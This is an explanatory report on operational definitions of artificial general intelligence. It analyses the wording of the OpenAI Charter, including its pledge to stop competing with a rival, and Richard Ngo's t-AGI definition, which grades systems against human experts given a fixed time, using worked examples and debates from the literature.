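# Operational definitions of AGI: beating most human experts and the OpenAI Charter

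## Where the term AGI came from and what an operational definition must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability, roughly at the human level or above it. The term contrasts with narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess. AI companies name AGI as their goal, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some contracts and laws depend on whether it exists yet, but there is no agreed test for it. This report focuses on two working definitions. One, from the Charter that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in 2018, is based on economically valuable work. The other compares AI with human experts on cognitive tasks, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave it a graded form in 2023.

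### One system, two verdicts

Whether a system is AGI can depend on the definition alone. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in an essay that AGI had arrived. As Musser (2026) recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, they argued that the large language models of the time (programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text) could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. That same year, in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) called it extremely unlikely that such models would grow into AGI with minor enhancements. They require a system to keep learning in real time throughout its life, and the models of 2023 acquired almost all their knowledge before release. The two sides disagreed partly about facts, since Voss and Jovanović also held that the models lacked robust reasoning. But both sides could accept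 that the models lacked lifelong learning and still disagree about whether they were AGI, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered open-ended ability enough.

The same thing happened with a much stronger system in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularize the term, tried the model and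 told Musser that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Brockman could accept that assessment and still believe OpenAI had reached AGI, because a machine that does a professional's work faster than the professional is a serious candidate for AGI by an economic measure, regardless of its creativity.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried to show systematically that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition used. The paper applied five families of definition, using the same evidence, to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It failed under those based on a ladder of capabilities, a psychological profile, and efficiency in learning new skills.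 Under the economic family, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labor. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is an illustration more than a measurement.

### How the term arose

The earliest known use of the term is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about molecular manufacturing and the arms races it might set off. Mark Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland, argued that advanced AI could produce the same dangers by itself. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to take in general knowledge and draw conclusions from it, and "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have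 to resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, because a war machine without people in it would act without delay or resistance. His definition is already close in spirit to OpenAI's, since it identifies AGI by the human work it can replace.

Almost nobody noticed Gubrud's use of the term, and today's usage comes from a second, independent coinage about five years later. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI around 2002 and wanted a less provocative title than their provisional one, "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Voss and Jovanović instead credit Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's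 paper only some years afterwards. The existing term "strong AI" didn't suit the editors because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

The researchers who took up the new term cared mostly about breadth. Musser distinguishes this from how well a system performs, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Goertzel himself calls the human level "an arbitrary point". But a definition needs some level, and Voss's version of the early definition was an AI that could "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, asks who decides which humans are competent, and notes that other researchers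 have since raised the standard to human experts. OpenAI's Charter also changed the tasks, from any cognitive task to economically valuable work.

### What makes a definition operational

Voss's wording conveys an idea but not how to check it. An operational definition allows observation or testing to show whether a given system meets it. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, declined to define "think" and instead asked whether an interrogator in a guessing game would misidentify the players as often when one was a machine as when they were a man and a woman. According to Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's game with an "employment test", in which programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably.

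Even the employment test needs more detail before anyone could run it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's primer *What is AGI?* (2013) outlines a version that involves drawing up a canonical list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each one (for a truck driver, the written and road tests for a commercial license), and counting how many exams a machine passes. Someone would still have to choose the jobs and set the pass marks.

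A test that anyone can check may also turn out to measure the wrong thing. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues supposed that whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, and as late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would be very close to machine "ultra-intelligence". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. MIRI takes this as a reason for humility about every operational definition, including the employment test it favors. Chess failed as a test of general intelligence because a special-purpose method was enough to win, and the usual protection against that is a long, varied list of tasks.

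### Six choices

Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. These hidden parameters can be broken down further into six, and anyone who defines AGI either settles each one or leaves readers to fill it in.

The *task set* is the range of tasks that count toward success. Voss and Jovanović require human-level cognition but not human dexterity, so their AGI can work through a screen, keyboard and mouse. In the "coffee test" from Goertzel and colleagues, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and work out how to make coffee, so software without a robot cannot pass, however well it reasons.

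The *comparison group* is the set of humans the system has to match or beat. One definition collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) sets the bar at an average human. The "Turing-AGI Test" described in *how to test for artificial general intelligence* sets it at a skilled human who carries out several days of work at a computer. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems at the level of top experts, and says that no single human has this type of intelligence, only a large group of experts combined. Even under a less strict definition, a system compared with accountants on accounting and with chemists on chemistry has to be broader than any person in the comparison group.

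A definition must also settle *how much counts as "most"*. A system that beats the comparison group on 60 out of 100 tasks beats it on most of them, but falls far short of the "essentially all" in Keep the Future Human's definition. The count also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. If preparing a company's annual accounts has fifty steps, a machine that can do 45 of them scores 90 percent when each step counts as a task, but zero when the whole job counts as one.

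Some definitions require that the system act on its own. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* lists an extreme version, which describes strong AI as an entirely autonomous computer system that human operators neither control nor influence. Voss and Jovanović require only that the system be "(semi-)autonomous". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. That is clear enough at the extremes, but less so for a model that drafts better contracts than most lawyers do when a lawyer must tell it what to draft and check the result. The model would meet a standard based only on the quality of its contracts, but not one that also required strict autonomy.

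An operational definition must settle whether *cost and speed* count. The researcher Tom Davidson's definition, quoted in *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022), requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Surveys of AI experts also include cost in their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Without such a clause, a system that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist but costs a thousand times as much would meet the definition, even though no hospital would buy it.

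The last choice is whether to define AGI by *capability*, what a system could do if people used it, or by *deployment*, what people actually use it for. Within a single proposal, Nilsson first required programs to perform people's jobs, then decided that being able to automate those jobs was enough, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. Systems could meet these two requirements years apart, since adoption also depends on law, custom and investment. A few definitions use the results of deployment instead. METR's *AGI*, an overview from an organization that evaluates AI systems, lists two such thresholds: $100 billion in profits and 10 percent growth in world GDP. METR itself prefers to speak of AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months.

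### The two definitions side by side

The table applies the six choices to the OpenAI Charter and to Ngo's version of the expert definition. Ngo grades systems by a length of time, t, so a "one-hour AGI" must beat experts who get an hour for each task. "Open" marks a choice that the wording does not settle, even where the surrounding text or the author's later remarks suggest an answer.

| | Charter definition (OpenAI, 2018) | Expert definition (Ngo, 2023) |
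|---|---|---|
| Wording | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | A system counts as t-AGI when "on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t" |
| Task set | Economically valuable work; open how far physical work counts | Cognitive tasks; open which tasks belong on the list |
| Comparison group | Open: "humans", at no stated level of skill | Most human experts, each with time t; open who is an expert |
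| How much counts as "most" | Open: no figure and no unit for counting work | Open: no figure for tasks or for experts |
| Must it act on its own? | Yes, "highly autonomous"; open how highly | Open: no mention |
| Do cost and speed count? | Open: no mention | The human's time is fixed at t; open for the AI's time and cost |
| Capability or deployment | Open: "outperform" fits either reading | Capability: a comparison on tasks is enough |

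## The OpenAI Charter definition, phrase by phrase

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles about a page long. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition appears in a parenthesis in the sentence that states the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI added no notes on how to apply the definition, so anyone who wants to use it as a test has to interpret five expressions.

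### "Highly autonomous"

In a weak sense, a system is autonomous if it finishes a task without step-by-step instructions, even if a person chose the task and checks the result. In a stronger sense, it can do a whole job, noticing what needs doing, setting priorities and working for weeks with no more supervision than an employee gets. In the strongest sense, it also chooses its own goals. The second sense fits the Charter best, because the definition compares machines with people at work, and few employees choose their firm's goals.

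*Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that a system can be general and still need constant human oversight, which would rule it out under the Charter. But people may also supervise a system for reasons unrelated to its ability. Suppose an AI prescribes drugs more accurately than doctors do, but the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription. The AI already qualifies if "autonomous" describes what it could do alone, but if the word describes how it works in practice, it won't qualify until the law changes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a gap between what AI agents can do by themselves and what humans can afford to verify. Within that gap, a firm may leave a system unsupervised just because checking it costs too much, which is no evidence that the system is competent.

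OpenAI's leaders do not seem to want autonomy in the strongest sense, where machines choose their own goals. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. If the Charter required that kind of autonomy, OpenAI's mission would be about something its leaders say they don't want.

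### One system or many

The plural "systems" could mean that AGI is a class of machines that each outperform humans at most work, or that many machines can do so together. Aguilera Briones allows for the collective reading by describing economic definitions as about "a system, or collection of systems".

Suppose a company sells 500 programs, each of which does one occupation better than people do and can do nothing else. If those occupations make up most of the economy, then AGI has arrived on the collective reading, even though no program is general. If each system has to meet the definition by itself, none of the 500 comes close. The difference matters most when work changes. A general system could take up an occupation that did not exist when it was built, but the company would have to build another specialized program.

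Many current AI products fall between these two cases because they run thousands of copies of one model with different instructions and tools. It seems natural to count the copies as one system, since they share the same trained model, but the Charter doesn't settle the question.

### "Outperform humans"

"Humans" could mean average adults, people who do the job for a living, or the best in each field. An average adult can't repair an aircraft engine or draft a complicated will, so a machine with modest professional skill would beat average adults at much paid work. Aguilera Briones reads "humans" as the workers in each occupation. This is the most sensible reading, since an employer considering a machine compares it with the people available for hire.

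OpenAI's later *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gives some support for a standard below expert level. It is about AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and it raises the possibility of systems that "exceed expert skill level in most domains" within ten years. If systems that beat experts come after AGI, then AGI itself presumably requires less, but OpenAI did not define either stage precisely enough to be sure.

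*Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that definitions also differ on whether AI must match people or exceed them. Google's version is "at least as capable as humans", so matching them is enough. The Charter's "outperform" is stricter, so a machine exactly as good as a human worker would not qualify.

Exact ties are rare, however. Machines are usually better than people in some respects and worse in others, and the Charter contains no rule for combining quality, cost and speed. Suppose a firm has 500 invoices to process. A bookkeeper takes two days, charges $600 and makes five mistakes. A program takes ten minutes, costs $5 and makes fifteen mistakes. A sensible firm would add the cost of the mistakes. If each mistake costs $20, the bookkeeper costs $700 in total and the program $305. If each costs $100, the totals are $1,100 and $1,505. The bookkeeper becomes the better choice when a mistake costs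 more than about $60, and the cost of a mistake depends on the firm's business, not on the program.

The humans' tools also matter. If the bookkeeper can use the latest AI, the program outperforms humans only when a person adds nothing to its work, and each improvement in AI raises the standard. The standard stays fixed if the bookkeeper has only software from 2018.

### "Economically valuable work"

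As the example of the annual accounts showed, a machine can score well on tasks and still fail at the whole job. Jobs also include work that job descriptions tend to leave out, such as calming an angry client or noticing that the boss has asked the wrong question. Tests usually cover tasks, as does GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that GDPval's tasks fall short of whole jobs that people hold for months. The words "highly autonomous" suggest that whole jobs are the right unit, because a machine that does nine-tenths of a job and hands the rest back to a person is working as an assistant.

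The Charter doesn't exclude physical labor, and plumbing, nursing and farming all have economic value. On a plain reading, software without a robot would have to outperform humans at enough desk work to make up most economically valuable work. Other definitions leave physical work out, including *Levels of AGI* (2023), a framework from Google DeepMind. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart criticize the framework for not explaining this exclusion, since physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. They see the choice to include or exclude physical work as a judgment about which work matters.

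They similarly argue that the Charter definition's focus on economic value assumes other types of work are less valuable. Parents who look after their own children, for example, do unpaid work that a nanny would charge for. Whether that work counts as economically valuable depends on whether value is measured by wages paid or by what the work would cost to buy.

### "Most"

Once we decide which work counts, we still have to choose a unit for measuring it. For example, an economy might have 100 workers and a total payroll of $100,000 a week, with 40 desk workers earning 60 percent of the wages ($1,500 each) and 60 manual workers earning the other 40 percent (about $667 each). If an AI outperforms humans at all of the desk work and none of the manual work, it is AGI when work is measured by wages, because it outperforms them at 60 percent of the work, but not when work is measured by headcount,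 because the share is then only 40 percent.

Counting unpaid work can reverse the result based on wages. Suppose people in this economy also do the equivalent of 75 full-time jobs in cooking, cleaning and child care at home, none of which the AI can do. At the manual wage, this work is worth $50,000 a week. The total value of work rises to $150,000 a week, and desk work makes up only 40 percent of it.

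| Work that counts | Unit | Share at which the AI outperforms humans | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paid work | Wages | $60,000 of $100,000 (60%) | Yes |
| All paid work | Workers | 40 of 100 (40%) | No |
| Paid desk work only | Wages or workers | 100% | Yes |
| Paid and unpaid work | Value at market wages | $60,000 of $150,000 (40%) | No |

Measuring work by wages fits a definition about economic value more naturally, although it favors a machine that does the work of well-paid people. Counting workers better reflects people's worry about how many of them could lose their jobs to automation.

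The table also uses the literal meaning of "most", more than half, but some thresholds are much higher. According to Aguilera Briones, a common threshold in forecasting and risk research is automating more than 90 percent of economic roles. The AI in the example would fall below that threshold under either count of all paid work.

### Why "most work" needs a reference year

The shares in the table describe the economy before anyone uses the AI. Once firms can buy desk work from a machine, the price of that work falls. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that wages for complex but measurable tasks will drop quickly toward the cost of the computing that can do them, however much training those tasks used to require. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing can do all economically valuable work, and finds that wages converge to the value of the computing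 resources needed to do the work. People whose old work has become cheap may find new work.

Suppose the price of the desk work in the example falls by nine-tenths, from $60,000 a week to $6,000. The 40 former desk workers move into new occupations that the AI can't do, where they earn $40,000 in total. Manual workers still earn $40,000. The economy now spends $86,000 a week on work, and the AI's share is 7 percent. The AI can still do everything it could do before. But if "most work" means most work in the current economy, measured by what people pay for it, then widespread use has stopped the AI from being AGI, although it was AGI before anyone used it.

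Something similar happened with farming, which once employed more than half of the workers in England. Machines now do much of that work, but nobody would say that farm machinery does most of the work in the English economy, because farming has become a small part of it.

The usual solution is to fix a reference year. The 90 percent threshold that Aguilera Briones describes applies to the economic roles of 2025, and it depends on whether machines could fill those roles, not on whether employers have adopted the machines. If the list of jobs came from 1800, tractors, power looms and trucks together might already outperform people at most work, and they would fail to count as AGI mainly because they need operators. A recent year avoids this problem. OpenAI did not name one, though 2018, when it published the Charter, would be a reasonable choice.

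A fixed list also has a weakness, because a machine could master every job of 2025 and be useless at jobs invented by 2030. One could instead wait for the economy to adjust, then require that the machine be able to do most of the work, including the new occupations. That test is harder to pass and closer to the ordinary meaning of "general", but nobody can apply it until the adjustment has happened. Even then, people's continued employment would not prove that machines couldn't do their jobs. In Restrepo's model, humans may keep some work that growth does not depend on, even though computing could do it too.

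### Is work a good measure of general intelligence?

The main argument for the Charter definition, as Aguilera Briones puts it, is that the arrival of AGI matters because of its effect on work, so a definition should measure that effect. Whether machines can do most paid work directly affects people's incomes and who holds economic power. The economy also supplies a long and varied list of tasks, which helps guard against the mistake people once made with chess. AI researchers did not write that list, and employers and customers already have ways to judge whether the work is done well.

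The main argument against defining AGI by economic value is that economic value is not a mental ability. Aguilera Briones objects that a system can displace workers because it is cheap and available in large numbers, without matching human thought. A system can also match human thought in areas with no labor market. Proving theorems as well as the greatest mathematicians would, by itself, bring a machine almost no closer to meeting the Charter definition, because few people earn a living by proving theorems.

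*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises a related objection that economically valuable tasks are only a subset of all tasks, so the definition is "clearly not general". This seems hasty, because any practical list of tasks is a subset of all tasks, and paid work covers more than most lists do. The objection is much stronger if a collection of narrow systems can meet the definition together, because then no single system needs to be general.

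The definition is also hard to check before deployment. Aguilera Briones considers the measurement possible in principle but enormous, and says it is hard to establish what machines could do without putting them to work. For example, testing whether a system can run a payroll office for a year may require letting it do so. Testing most occupations this way would mean deploying the system across the economy, which would be too late for the definition to serve as a warning. Trials in a sample of workplaces would help, but someone would have to choose the sample and decide how far the results apply elsewhere.

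Some economic tests are much easier to check. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite one from Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months, a result anyone can check on a bank statement. But a program that was good only at trading might pass, so this test lacks most of the breadth that makes the Charter definition attractive.

The Charter wording gets a middle mark, "partial", on all five of the paper's criteria. One criterion is whether a definition is explicit about autonomy, and "partial" is a little harsh there. The Charter explicitly requires autonomy, though it gives no way to tell how much is enough.

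### The pledge to stop competing

OpenAI wrote the definition to identify what the Charter's promises are about, not as a test. OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all. It also says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI.

OpenAI's most unusual promise in the Charter was to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI made this promise because it was worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

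Success here means building AGI, so the ambiguities in the definition also affect the trigger. Suppose a rival's AI is rapidly improving at desk work, but the rival has no robots. A forecaster might give the rival a 70 percent chance of reaching AGI within two years if "most" refers to wages, and a 15 percent chance if it refers to headcount. OpenAI would have to start assisting the rival under the first reading but could keep competing under the second, even though the forecaster's view of the rival's technology is the same in both.

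OpenAI did not say who would make this forecast. If OpenAI makes it, the company has a commercial reason to conclude that the rival is still far from AGI or not careful enough about safety to deserve help. The trigger is only an example of what a typical condition "might be". The pledge also seems written for a case in which one project is clearly ahead, and it gives little guidance if several companies, including OpenAI, each have a better-than-even chance.

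### OpenAI's other descriptions of AGI

In a 2023 statement of its plans, OpenAI described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition omits work, economic value and autonomy. A model that answers every question better than any person, but acts only when asked, would meet it but not the Charter definition. Competent machines could also take over most paid jobs without being generally smarter than the people they replaced. "Generally" could mean "in every area" or "on the whole". In the same statement, OpenAI called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which suggests it did not expect a sharp boundary. Yet it also cited the Charter's promise to assist other projects, which depends on knowing how close a project is to that point.

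In July 2024 OpenAI introduced a five-level scale. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reported that Level 1 is conversational chatbots, Level 2 is human-level problem solving, Level 3 is agents that take actions, Level 4 is AI that can aid in invention, and Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Executives reportedly told employees that OpenAI was at Level 1 and about to reach Level 2. No level is labeled AGI, and Goldman asked whether AGI would come at Level 4, Level 5 or some later stage.

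The Charter definition does not match any single level. Its requirement of autonomy suggests at least Level 3, where systems begin to act. Even Level 5, where an AI can do the work of an organization, may not be enough. An AI that could do all the work of an insurance company would not necessarily be able to build houses or treat patients, and one organization does only a small part of the work in an economy.

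*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) repeated that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI. Its five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman did not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing. He wrote instead that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Companies can collaborate and still compete, and Altman gave no probability that would trigger collaboration. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the post with the Charter and found that the focus had moved from long-term risks and the safe development of AGI toward AI as a tool already changing society.

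Altman has used the term loosely elsewhere too. At a summit in New Delhi earlier in 2026, according to Mint, he said that AGI "feels pretty close" and pointed to systems that can independently do research or write code. Those two kinds of work are far from most of the work people do. In June, Altman and Pachocki set a goal of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". In context, the phrase seems to mean a very capable assistant rather than a machine that could outperform humans at most paid work, as the Charter definition would require.

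By November 30, 2026, OpenAI was discussing a different threshold. Its *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also presents competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, whereas the Charter places more emphasis on the risk that competition could leave too little time for safety.

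### Does the Charter still stand?

None of these later descriptions has replaced the Charter's text. Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the text had not changed since at least March 2019. The definition and the promise to assist a rival were still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Tech Trenches reported in September that the definition was still there, even though Brockman was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

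The Charter also gained some official backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) commits the new company to publishing the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's attorney general secured a similar commitment as a condition for not objecting to the reorganization (Delaware News, 2025).

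These agreements do not make every promise in the Charter enforceable. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had opposed the original reorganization plan, welcomed the company's renewed commitment to stop competing with a rival and assist it under certain conditions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But the group pointed out that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document, and it is not there.

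The definition of AGI may have even less protection. In the tax filings that Willison compared, OpenAI cut its mission statement in 2024 to a single sentence, which mentions AGI but doesn't define it. California's memorandum requires 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit parent consents to a change in the company's legal mission, but it doesn't list Charter revisions among the changes that require notice. OpenAI might be able to redefine AGI without formally changing its mission. However, the memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" on OpenAI's website, and a regulator could argue that this phrase means the existing text.

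Not For Private Gain (2026) returned to the subject in September, shortly before the new company's first annual report on its mission was due. It asked OpenAI to confirm in the report that it would still stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to explain what it had done to prepare for that.

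## AGI as beating most human experts

The expert definition counts tasks whether or not anyone pays for them. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023) grades systems by how much time the experts get. A *t-AGI* beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do each task. Ngo was working at OpenAI when he published the post, but he said his predictions drew on no inside information.

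### From one second to one year

The letter t can stand for any length of time. Ngo described six values and gave examples of the tasks at each.

| Time t | Tasks at which the system must beat experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognizing objects in images; judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Looking up a fact; blurring an object in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | Diagnosing a patient; sitting an exam |
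| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper; negotiating a business deal |
| 1 month | Founding a startup; writing a new operating system |
| 1 year | "Basically everything" |

Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take people longer than a year, but Ngo thinks people can almost always split them into parts that don't require understanding the whole. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from one-hour AGIs.

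The wording and the examples don't quite match. Read literally, the wording keeps the tasks the same at every level and changes only how long the experts get. An expert who has one second to write an operating system will produce nothing, so any program that writes a few useful lines wins, and a chatbot passes the low levels with almost no effort. The examples suggest a harder standard, where each level consists of the tasks that people can reasonably do in time t. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) credits Ngo with proposing to measure AI by human working time, and also sorts tasks by how long people need.

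To describe machines that are far better than any one expert, Ngo added a number of people, n, to the definition. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. For example, a (1 month, 10)-AGI would beat any team of ten working for a month. By superintelligence, Ngo usually means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year. One commenter objected that 8 billion people can't collaborate on a task, so nobody could run the comparison. The extended definition is also stricter because it replaces "most experts" with "any group". A (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat every individual human, while a one-hour AGI only has to beat most experts.

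### Why a scale, and why experts

Ngo prefers a scale because he thinks a single threshold becomes less appropriate as AI gets closer to it. He chose time as the scale because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very difficult. Humans still struggle with it, although evolution presumably selected strongly for it. Neural networks have the further problem that the longer a task runs, the further they get from the situations in their training data. Training on long tasks also needs more computing power, and each attempt takes more time, so developers can't gather as much data. If Ngo is right, machines should generally master short tasks before long ones. One commenter doubted the evolutionary part of the argument, saying that humans became capable of abstract thought only about 50,000 years ago, so evolution may have had too little time to make them good at long abstract projects.

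Ngo compares machines with experts because most people have very little experience with most tasks. If most people can't program at all, someone who has taken a week of lessons is better at programming than most humans. He doubts that it matters much exactly how good the experts are, as long as they are not laypeople.

The definition limits the human's time but not the machine's time or computing power. Ngo suggests that a principled version would measure what fraction of the world's computing power a task needs. He left this out because he expects that the hard part is usually being able to do a task at all, and that a machine that can do it will almost always need only a negligible fraction. Even if he is right, a negligible fraction of the world's computing power can cost more than an expert's salary. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review of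 METR's tests of AI on long tasks, notes that those tests also don't account for the time AIs take.

### What the double "most" allows

Ngo's definition uses "most" twice, for tasks and for experts, and a commenter took both to mean more than half. Suppose we test two systems on 100 tasks and compare them with 100 experts in each task.

| | Tasks on which it beats most experts | Comparisons won, out of 10,000 | t-AGI? |
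|---|---|---|---|
| System A beats 51 experts on each of 51 tasks and fails the other 49 tasks | 51 | 2,601 | Yes |
| System B beats 49 experts on each of the 100 tasks | 0 | 4,900 | No |

System B wins almost twice as many comparisons as System A. It is close to a typical expert in every field, which no human is, and most employers would prefer it to System A, which fails at nearly half of what they ask. But System B doesn't qualify, because it doesn't beat most experts at anything. System A does, even though its failures could all be in one important area, such as every task that involves images.

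This matters in practice because real systems are uneven. A commenter on the LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* (2025) guessed that GPT might be superhuman at about half of the economically viable tasks that people do on computers while still making very basic mistakes, a profile roughly like System A's.

Unevenness also affects the value of t. Suppose a system can beat experts who get a day on 30 of the 100 tasks, experts who get an hour on another 30, and only experts who get a second on the remaining 40. It is a one-hour AGI because it beats one-hour experts on 60 tasks, and its weakness on the other 40 doesn't change that. When a commenter on Ngo's post asked how to classify such systems, another reader gave essentially this answer and added that someone would still need a procedure for choosing the tasks.

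A higher threshold would help, since neither A nor B would qualify if a system had to beat 90 percent of experts on 90 percent of tasks. But any cutoff ignores how far a system is above or below it. Percentile scales avoid this by reporting the level itself. Ngo's view that the exact standard of expertise hardly matters is reasonable if machines improve quickly from the level of a middling expert to that of the best. The same reasoning doesn't apply to "most" tasks, because a machine can improve quickly at some tasks and remain useless at others.

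### Years of learning behind a quick answer

The researcher Steven Byrnes made the most detailed objection in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He argued that the physicist Ed Witten can answer many questions about string theory in one second that were far beyond the AI of 2023, because he has spent years building intuitions. A chess grandmaster could likewise easily beat GPT-4 after looking at the board for one second. Ngo's definition counts only the time an expert spends on the task, so it leaves out the earlier learning that makes up most of the work.

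Byrnes gave an example from his own career, when he helped design an unusual type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he could immediately list the consequences of a change such as using a weaker laser, even if nobody had suggested that change before. The impressive part was the month or two of learning, and he could not have got the same knowledge from the internet.

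Ngo replied that doing a month of new research on lidar is a one-month task, so it requires a one-month AGI. He argued that it is unfair to test a machine on the specific questions one expert has been studying, and that GPT-4 would probably know plenty about lidar in general that the expert didn't. Byrnes suggested letting Witten pose the question, so that no one could suspect it had been picked to make the machine fail. Ngo answered that an AI could equally pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes thought this was cheating, because the AI of the time couldn't answer Witten's question however long it ran. Ngo said this asymmetry was the point of the definition, which compares what AIs can do in any amount of time with what humans can do in a limited time.

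Ngo's reply is consistent, but it excludes a lot of what makes experts valuable. Many professionals spend their days answering questions about one machine, client or piece of software. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this familiarity by giving outside contractors some repairs from METR's own software, which took them 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. The same AI can therefore have a much larger t if the experts are skilled newcomers than if they already know the job.

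Byrnes preferred to rate a task by how long it would take to train someone who had read the entire internet but had no special training in the field. Ngo pointed out that some tasks would count as easy by this measure even though the AI of 2023 couldn't do them. For example, a college graduate needs no training to finish a long video game or to spend a month planning an event.

Another commenter disputed that a one-year AGI could do basically everything, since it takes people more than a year to become a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. If machines could do every existing profession but couldn't learn new ones, people would still have work as new professions arose. Ngo's remark about splitting up long projects doesn't help much here, because each year of a surgeon's training builds on the years before. But the scale can extend beyond one year, and a ten-year AGI would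 have to learn surgery better than most people could in ten years.

### Tasks of equal length

Tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Byrnes compared summarizing a 10,000-page book with doing original lidar research, each of which would take a person about a month. He expected AI to manage the summary soon but thought the research was "forever beyond" large language models, because a researcher has to build a web of new concepts from nothing.

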